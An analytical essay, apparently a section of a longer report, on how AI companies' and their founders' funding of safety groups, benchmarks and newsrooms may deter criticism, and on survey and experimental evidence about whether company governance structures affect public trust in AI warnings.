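Some of the money that Anthropic's founders give away may go to groups that outsiders rely on to criticise the company. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* argues that this has already happened. It claims that Anthropic's leadership built most of the organisations working on AI safety and is roughly their "sole funder", and that this deters researchers from criticising the company for fear of losing grants or jobs.

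The claim is wrong about past funding, since none of the donors described here runs Anthropic. The largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By one count, the couple has given about $336 million to AI safety. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave roughly $51 million in 2024, most of it to AI safety. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum network, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million.

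A safety group that receives no grant from Anthropic may still depend on donors with ties to the company. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested in it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for years, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. A group that depends on Tallinn, Moskovitz or Open Philanthropy may well suspect that its donors like Anthropic.

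The claim may also become true. Eighty per cent of the seven founders' shares would be worth about $112 billion at the offering price. If they gave 1% of that to AI safety, they would be giving more than three times what Moskovitz and Tuna have given. Employees will also have money to donate.

The prospect of funding could deter criticism without any threat. Suppose a group hopes for a $3 million grant from an Anthropic founder, and thinks that publishing a harsh report about the company would cut its chances from 50% to 40%. Publishing would then reduce its expected funding by $300,000, or about two salaries. The group might publish a milder version even if the founder would have admired the harsh one.

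The public record only partly supports this. The Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic has received relatively little criticism from safety groups. But Calvin attacked the company's draft federal bill, Soares signed the MisAnthropic Statement, and METR published an unflattering assessment two weeks before the listing. METR already refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. This is a practical response to the problem, and it suggests that some people think the money could influence a group.

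Safety groups might also criticise Anthropic less because they think it behaves better than its competitors. Observers cannot tell from a group's silence alone whether it agrees with Anthropic or fears it.

The Center for AI Safety's own history is a useful test of its theory about funding. Open Philanthropy gave the center more than $5 million in 2022, but the center still organised the most damaging public statement about Anthropic so far. It also competes with other safety groups for donations and attention, so it could benefit from describing them as compromised.

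Donors can shape a debate without changing anyone's opinion. Anthropic's staff mostly believe that safe AI is possible and that technical research is the way to get it, so they will probably fund people who think so too. Those people will hire more staff, publish more and meet more legislators than groups that campaign for a halt to AI development. Legislators would then hear an unrepresentative selection of views even if every speaker were honest.

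### Benchmarks, universities and newsrooms

AI companies and their early backers have paid for much of the other expertise that legislators and journalists use. The table lists some of the larger grants.

| Who paid | Who received it | Amount | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | CSET, the research centre at Georgetown | $55 million | 2019 |
| OpenAI | American Journalism Project, which supports local news | $5 million, plus up to $5 million in credits for OpenAI's models | 2023 |
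| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists | A fund for independent safety research | Over $10 million | 2023 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | The Lenfest Institute's AI programme for newspapers | Up to $10 million, half of it in credits | 2024 |
| OpenAI | Universities and other research institutions | $50 million in grants, computing and model access | 2025 |
| OpenAI Foundation | More than 200 organisations | About $41 million | 2025 |

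In 2023, CSET published a brief that praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot. CSET's founding donor had ties to Anthropic's founders, and Toner, who co-wrote the brief, had worked for that donor. Readers should know about these ties, but funding ties matter most when readers have to take the speaker's word for something. In this case they can check the argument themselves, because the brief explains why the delay was costly.

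The OpenAI Foundation's $41 million in grants was about 0.02% of the value of its holdings. The foundation invited applications in September 2025, while California's attorney general was still deciding whether to oppose OpenAI's restructuring and a coalition of Californian nonprofits was urging him to be strict. The timing gave local charities a reason to stay out of the argument. To show that it kept any of them out, someone would have to find charities that left the coalition or declined to join because they had applied for a grant.

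FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, is a better-documented case. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released it in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions.

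Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about Epoch's partnership with OpenAI. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors. It also said OpenAI had verbally promised not to train models on the problems.

OpenAI's money influenced what Epoch told the public, because the contract required Epoch to keep the funding secret, but there is no good evidence that it influenced the scores. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it reported a result of about 10%, far below OpenAI's figure. The two tests used different versions of the model and probably different amounts of computing, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI cheated. Still, if Epoch had wanted to please its funder, it could easily have justified not publishing the result.

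Hidden funding is worse than open funding because listeners can't take it into account. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Cyberattacks & Datacenter Moratorium Bill*, OpenAI organised a coalition in 2026 to promote child safety in AI and claimed as partners child safety organisations that did not know OpenAI was involved. A legislator who received a letter from such a coalition might count it as the views of several independent organisations when it was closer to the view of one.

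### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI has demanded to know who funds its critics. In 2025, during Musk's lawsuit against it, the company subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. Calvin said that a sheriff's deputy delivered one of the subpoenas to his home. OpenAI sought his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding it. Calvin said Musk was not. The question was reasonable, since a competitor secretly paying nonprofits to attack OpenAI would be doing what critics accuse AI companies of doing. Musk had donated to the Future of Life Institute years earlier.

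But the demands went well beyond that question. Encode was campaigning for SB 53 at the time, and its messages about the bill had little to do with whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

A subpoena is expensive for a small organisation even if it has nothing to hide. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, said that insurers refused to cover it because of the dispute with OpenAI. The subpoenas are strong evidence that OpenAI put pressure on its critics. They are weak evidence that it silenced them, since the Midas Project and Encode both continued to criticise the company, but any count of silenced critics would miss groups that decided never to start.

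### What would show influence

Comparing groups that take Anthropic's money with groups that don't would give only weak evidence that funding discourages criticism. Suppose 4 of 20 funded groups and 12 of 20 unfunded groups criticised the company's weakened scaling policy. The money might have kept some funded groups quiet, or Anthropic's donors might have chosen groups that already liked the company.

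A better study would follow the same groups over time. A researcher could compare what each group published about Anthropic before and after receiving its first large grant, and check whether its criticism of OpenAI and Google also changed. If a group became gentler only with Anthropic, its donors would be the obvious explanation. Drafts would be even more convincing evidence, particularly if a harsh paragraph disappeared after a donor had read it.

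The same method works for investors. The most informative cases are those where an investor and a company want different laws, as with Nvidia, and the company would lose nothing by adopting the investor's position.

Much of this research is currently impossible because American donors can give through donor-advised funds, which publish their grants but do not have to disclose whose money paid for each one. Anthropic's founders could solve that problem for their own donations by naming every recipient. They could also irrevocably commit several years of funding to groups that have criticised the company, so that those groups could publish another harsh report without losing the money.

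## Whether audiences take structure into account

If audiences never think about who appoints a company's board, its governance structure can still change what the company says, but not how much anyone believes it. Naming every donor, or disclosing a trust or controlling charity, would help only listeners who look at that information. Most of the evidence comes from opinion polls and from experiments on other kinds of speaker.

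### AI scientists compared with other scientists

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general among a national panel of American adults. Participants rated each group on 13 items using a five-point scale. The climate science survey had 1,538 participants in November 2023, and the latest survey on AI and science in general had 1,716 in February 2025. AI scientists had the worst overall ratings. In the table, a higher score is always more favourable.

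| Item | AI, 2025 | Science in general, 2025 | Climate science, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Unbiased in their area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

People rate AI scientists 0.26 points lower than scientists in general on competence and 0.59 points lower on trustworthiness. They seem to doubt AI scientists' motives much more than their knowledge, and a trust or a controlling charity is supposed to address doubts about motives. But the ratings cover AI scientists as a single group, so they don't measure whether people trust a professor more than someone who works for OpenAI.

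Views of AI scientists were not very partisan in 2025. Liberals rated them 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with a gap of 1.32 points for climate scientists. Views of some companies have become more partisan. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

### What people think of each company

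Many Americans can't take Anthropic's trust into account because they don't know that Anthropic exists. Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026), in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, surveyed 2,187 registered voters in March and found that 47% had heard of it. Only 15% had heard of xAI. (Just 1.8% claimed to know Moros, a company the researchers had invented, so few people were ticking names at random.)

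People who recognize the names of AI companies often can't tell the companies apart. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) collected spoken answers to open questions from 1,087 adults, most of whom had little to say about any particular AI company. Those with opinions talked about ethical conduct, privacy and surveillance, and whether a company puts profit before the public good. The last concern is close to what governance structures are meant to address, but people can judge it from the news without knowing who elects a company's directors.

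The next table combines the awareness figures with ratings from Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a May poll of 1,566 registered voters. The companies in the table have four different forms of control.

| Company | Who controls it | Voters who had heard of it | Overall view of the company | Chief executive's net rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
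| Microsoft | Ordinary shareholders | At least 92% | Positive | Satya Nadella, −3 |
| Anthropic | Its co-founders and a trust | 47% | Negative | Dario Amodei, −33 |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit | 74% | Negative | Sam Altman, −51 |
| Meta | Its founder | At least 92% | Negative | Mark Zuckerberg, −66 |

Voters preferred the company with the most ordinary structure. They probably weren't thinking about structure at all, since they have used Microsoft's software for decades and many of them associate OpenAI and Anthropic with losing their jobs. When the pollsters asked which of eight technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none or were unsure. Google came first with 10%. (Veleonis sells advice on public opinion, so it gains when companies worry about theirs, but its main findings agree with other polls.)

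Anthropic does much better in the Axios Harris ranking of 100 well-known companies, where it came 15th and OpenAI 68th. The method explains part of the difference. About 325 people rated each company, and they rated only companies they said they were familiar with (The Harris Poll, 2026). People who know Anthropic well enough to rate it are unusual. In Alvarez and colleagues' survey, awareness of the company was 26 points higher among voters with postgraduate degrees than among those with no education beyond high school.

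Both OpenAI and Anthropic have mission guardians, so having one can't explain the gap of 53 places between them. Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons is a more likely explanation, because the survey ran from mid-February to early March, when the dispute was in the news. Slingshot Strategies found that people across party lines praised the refusal. However, its question first described what Anthropic had refused and how the government had punished it, which invited sympathy, and no comparison group was asked a neutral version. Still, respondents seemed to recognise the refusal as a costly signal, even if they didn't know the term.

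The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports a CNBC and Generation Lab survey in which more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI. About 70% distrusted Altman and Zuckerberg. More than two-thirds also distrusted the heads of Alphabet, Nvidia, Palantir and SpaceX, according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026). Amodei called the public's view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and traced it to a decades-old suspicion of companies and governments. If he is right, a governance structure unique to one company can't do much to reduce that distrust.

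Changes in trust don't track governance structure either. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that seven of the ten leading AI brands had lost net trust in the United States over a year. The only brand with a notable gain was Gemini, owned by Google, an ordinary corporation.

### Trust in companies to regulate themselves

The public also doubts AI companies in general. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The figure was the same in August 2024, before OpenAI restructured and Anthropic's trust elected most of the company's board. Neither event could have changed many people's views, but the companies' promises in the meantime did not raise confidence.

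Public distrust extends to the government as well as the companies. In the same survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

Anthropic (2026) published a much larger survey, for which YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in late 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. The figure for AI companies was the lowest for any institution in the survey. Anthropic had a reason to publish a figure that does not obviously help it, because it used the results to promote its own proposals, which include compulsory independent testing.

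The gap between 15% and 43% is the best evidence in these polls that people care about a speaker's independence. It suggests that an AI company would gain more credibility by having an outside expert confirm its warning than by describing its own board. The survey didn't define "independent", though, and people might disagree about whether METR, which works inside Anthropic's offices, qualifies.

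The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports a Quinnipiac University poll that included a question closer to motive. OpenAI's mission names all of humanity as its beneficiary, but only 5% of the poll's 1,397 respondents thought that organisations representing their interests were leading the development of AI, and 47% said this was not so.

None of this stops people from agreeing with the companies' warnings. A September poll of 1,277 adults, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, found that 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. While 55% thought slowing down was a good idea and 13% thought it was a bad one, 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll taken the same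 week, also found that people wanted AI to slow down but tended to doubt that companies would manage it responsibly on their own.

Many Americans therefore seem to hold roughly the same position as Toner and McCauley, who accept that AI is dangerous and want someone other than the companies in charge. The polls can't show that the companies' warnings persuaded anyone, because people could have reached the same view after the break-in at Hugging Face or out of worry about their jobs. Slingshot Strategies quoted Elon Musk's warnings about AI to its respondents and then asked whether they trusted him to manage the risks. The warnings resonated with many of them, but a majority did not trust him, and several pointed out unprompted that he was building the technology he warned about.

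A company that wins the public's trust might weaken support for the laws it says it wants. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found in American survey data that people who trusted companies to develop AI safely were less likely to support regulation, while people who trusted the government to regulate AI were more likely to support it. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because people who dislike regulation already tend to favour companies. But if trust in companies does reduce support for regulation, Anthropic's reputation for safety could make its warnings less useful to legislators who want to act on them.

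### Experiments on speakers with something to gain

Polls show whom people trust but not why. Psychologists have studied the reasons by changing one fact about a speaker while keeping the message the same, but most of these experiments used speakers unconnected to AI.

In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams gave students an argument for either stronger or weaker courts, and attributed it to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. The students evidently considered what the criminal stood to gain and found him more credible when he argued against his own interest.

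An AI company could earn the same credit if listeners could tell that a warning hurts it. What a criminal wants from a court is obvious, but even Anthropic's critics disagree about whether its warnings are good for business, so an ordinary listener can hardly be sure. The result therefore applies best to AI companies in clear cases, such as when a developer reports that a model it already sells has failed a test.

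Telling listeners about a conflict of interest may not help them much. For *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had students guess how much money was in a jar of coins they saw only briefly. Advisers who could look more closely suggested a figure. The average suggestion was about $16 when advisers were rewarded for accurate guesses, about $20 when they earned more for high guesses and kept this secret, and about $24 when the students knew about the arrangement. The advisers may have felt freer to mislead students who had been warned, or may have exaggerated because they expected the students to discount their advice.

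The students discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but not enough. Their average guess was about $17 when the conflict was hidden and $18 when it was disclosed, so disclosure left them further from the $14 that students guessed with honest advisers.

For AI companies, the students' side of this experiment is more relevant than the advisers'. Like the students, a senator who knows that an executive owns shares still has to decide how much to discount the executive's claims, and the disclosure doesn't help with that. The advisers gave advice once, to strangers who could not check it, whereas a company has a reputation to protect and rivals who will contradict it. Companies that cite a trust or a charity are telling listeners that their conflict of interest is smaller than it looks, and Cain and colleagues did not test the effect of such claims.

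Professionals can discount industry-funded research too much. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues sent 503 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. The summaries varied at random in how rigorous the trial was and who had funded it. The odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug were about half as high when the funder was a drug company as when it was the National Institutes of Health. Doctors penalised industry funding about as much in rigorous trials as in poor ones.

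A legislator's staff reading a developer's safety report are in a similar position to those doctors, so this result probably applies to them better than the others do. It suggests that they might trust a careful test less because of who ran it. Doctors can often find a publicly funded trial instead, but someone who distrusts a developer's tests of an unreleased model may have no others to read.

Nonprofit status also affects how people judge an organisation. Aaker, Vohs and Mogilner tested this in three experiments in *Nonprofits Are Seen as Warm and For-Profits as Competent* (2010). In one, people were shown a bag from Mozilla, with a web address ending in either ".org" or ".com". Those who saw ".org" rated Mozilla as warmer but less competent, and were less willing to buy the bag. In another experiment, an endorsement from a credible source removed the nonprofit's disadvantage, and people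 admired an organisation that seemed both warm and competent.

Warmth and competence roughly match the two parts of credibility, so a nonprofit's gain on motive might offset its loss on knowledge. OpenAI should lose little on knowledge, because hundreds of millions of people have used its products and can see that it knows how to build AI. It could therefore benefit from looking like a charity, but only among people who know that a charity controls it. Also, people's willingness to buy a bag may not predict whether they will believe a warning.

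*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among people who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, next to a picture of Altman with one of the other party's leaders. Those people also argued back more.

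So doubt about whose side a speaker is on can noticeably reduce the speaker's influence, although ChatGPT kept most of its own. A vaguer message, that the model had some bias its makers were trying to correct, had a smaller effect. Learning that a company answers to investors may be more like the vague message than the partisan one, since most people don't think of investors as an opposing side.

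Source labels sometimes don't change how persuasive a message is. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) attributed the same policy arguments to either an expert AI model or a human policy expert, and the AI label made them no less persuasive. A sentence about who elects a company's directors is a subtler label, so it may not affect persuasiveness either.

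### What officials hear from companies

Legislators and regulators have staff who can look up a company's charter, so they could take its structure into account even if the public doesn't. The available studies measure how much officials hear from companies, not whether officials consider how those companies are governed.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach argues that senators adopted the industry's ideas that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead it. At the first hearing, Altman said he hoped AI could one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, and added that current systems could not. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive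 uses" and left out the caveat.

Other examples fit less well. Leach pairs an Nvidia executive's remark that the AI genie was already out of the bottle with a similar one by Senator Cory Booker, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. The industry was also less dominant than Leach suggests. Leach lists 17 witnesses at the first five hearings. Eight worked for technology companies, and three of those eight ran small firms that deal with synthetic media. The sixth hearing was for former insiders, including Toner.

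Senators who repeat a company's hopes are relying on it for ideas, whatever they think of its motives. Leach did not compare how senators treated Altman, who ran a company controlled by a charity, with how they treated Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Senator Kennedy asked Altman about his pay but not about who could dismiss him.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups cited more than nine, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

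This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, at least in public comments. It doesn't show that regulators rely on companies less. A developer that describes its own unpublished tests may cite nothing and still tell an agency something nobody else knows. Tran and colleagues suggest that some commenters lean on assertion or on their own authority, which works only if the reader already finds them credible. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of it had not been through peer review, against 38% for universities. (The business category covers firms of every kind, not just AI developers.)

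Tran and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether comments change rules. Some research found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, but in an analysis of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may quote a company mainly to show a court that it considered the comments it received.

### An experiment that would settle the question

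No published experiment seems to have kept an AI warning the same while varying who owns or controls the company that issues it. The closest is *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025), in which 600 people in Singapore graded imaginary AI companies whose traits varied at random. Companies that fully explained their technology scored 1.8 points higher than those that explained nothing. Those that understood its benefits for society and listened to customers scored 1.5 points higher than those that did neither. Following international standards instead of the company's own code added only 0.6 points.

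Of these traits, outside standards are the most similar to a governance structure, and participants gave them a little weight. But participants had to take every description as true. A real company may lie about listening to the public, and governance structure is supposed to help with that problem. The companies in the study also issued no warnings, so participants never had to decide whether to believe one.

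*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly gave AI experts one of four written warnings, including one by Stuart Russell and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Because each author had written a different text, differences in the experts' reactions could come from the author or the argument.

A better experiment would give everyone the same short statement about an AI risk and vary only the description of its source.

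| What participants read about the source | What it would test |
|---|---|
| An AI company, with no other details | The starting point for the other company versions |
| An AI company whose shareholders elect the board | Whether a reminder about investors lowers belief |
| An AI company whose board a nonprofit appoints | The effect of nonprofit control |
| An AI company where trustees with no financial stake elect most directors | The effect of a trust |
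| The same trust, plus a sentence on who can overrule it | Whether people care if the structure binds |
| A university scientist with no stake in any company | How much independence is worth |

Half of each group would read a warning and the other half a reassurance, because a governance structure might make only one of them more believable. The company should be fictional at first, so that opinions of Altman or Amodei don't affect the results. The risk should be fairly concrete. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, so a statement about extinction might persuade too few people to reveal any difference between sources.

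Before and after reading, participants would estimate the chance that the risk is serious and rate their support for a specific law from 0 to 100. They would also say how honest and knowledgeable the source seemed, and a final question would check whether they remembered who controlled it. It would be useful to add a version of the experiment in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), in which one group read a general warning about AI persuasion and another also read about the motives of the chatbot it was about to talk to. Describing a company's motives in the same way would show whether people ignore structure because they don't care or because nobody has explained why it matters.

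The experiment would need many participants because the effects could be small. If support for the law has a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 3-point difference between two groups four times out of five takes about 1,100 people per group. Also measuring support beforehand could cut that to about 390 per group, if people's answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8. Twelve groups would then need about 4,700 people, roughly twice as many as DiGiuseppe and Robison had.

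Researchers could also estimate how much participants should respond to a warning by asking how often they think each kind of company would issue it if the danger were real, and how often if it weren't. With the figures from the earlier worked example, a warning should raise a 20% estimate to 27% if the company profits from warning and to 67% if it doesn't. Someone who gives those figures but moves to 27% in both cases understands why the structure matters but doesn't take it into account.

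The version with the sentence about who can overrule the trust would matter most to the companies. If people find the trust just as credible after reading that sentence, a weak trust helps a company's public credibility as much as a strong one and constrains the company less.

Legislative staff should take the test too, since they are the audience the companies most want to persuade. Few researchers could recruit 4,700 of them, but comparing just two versions, ordinary shareholders and the trust, would require about 780.
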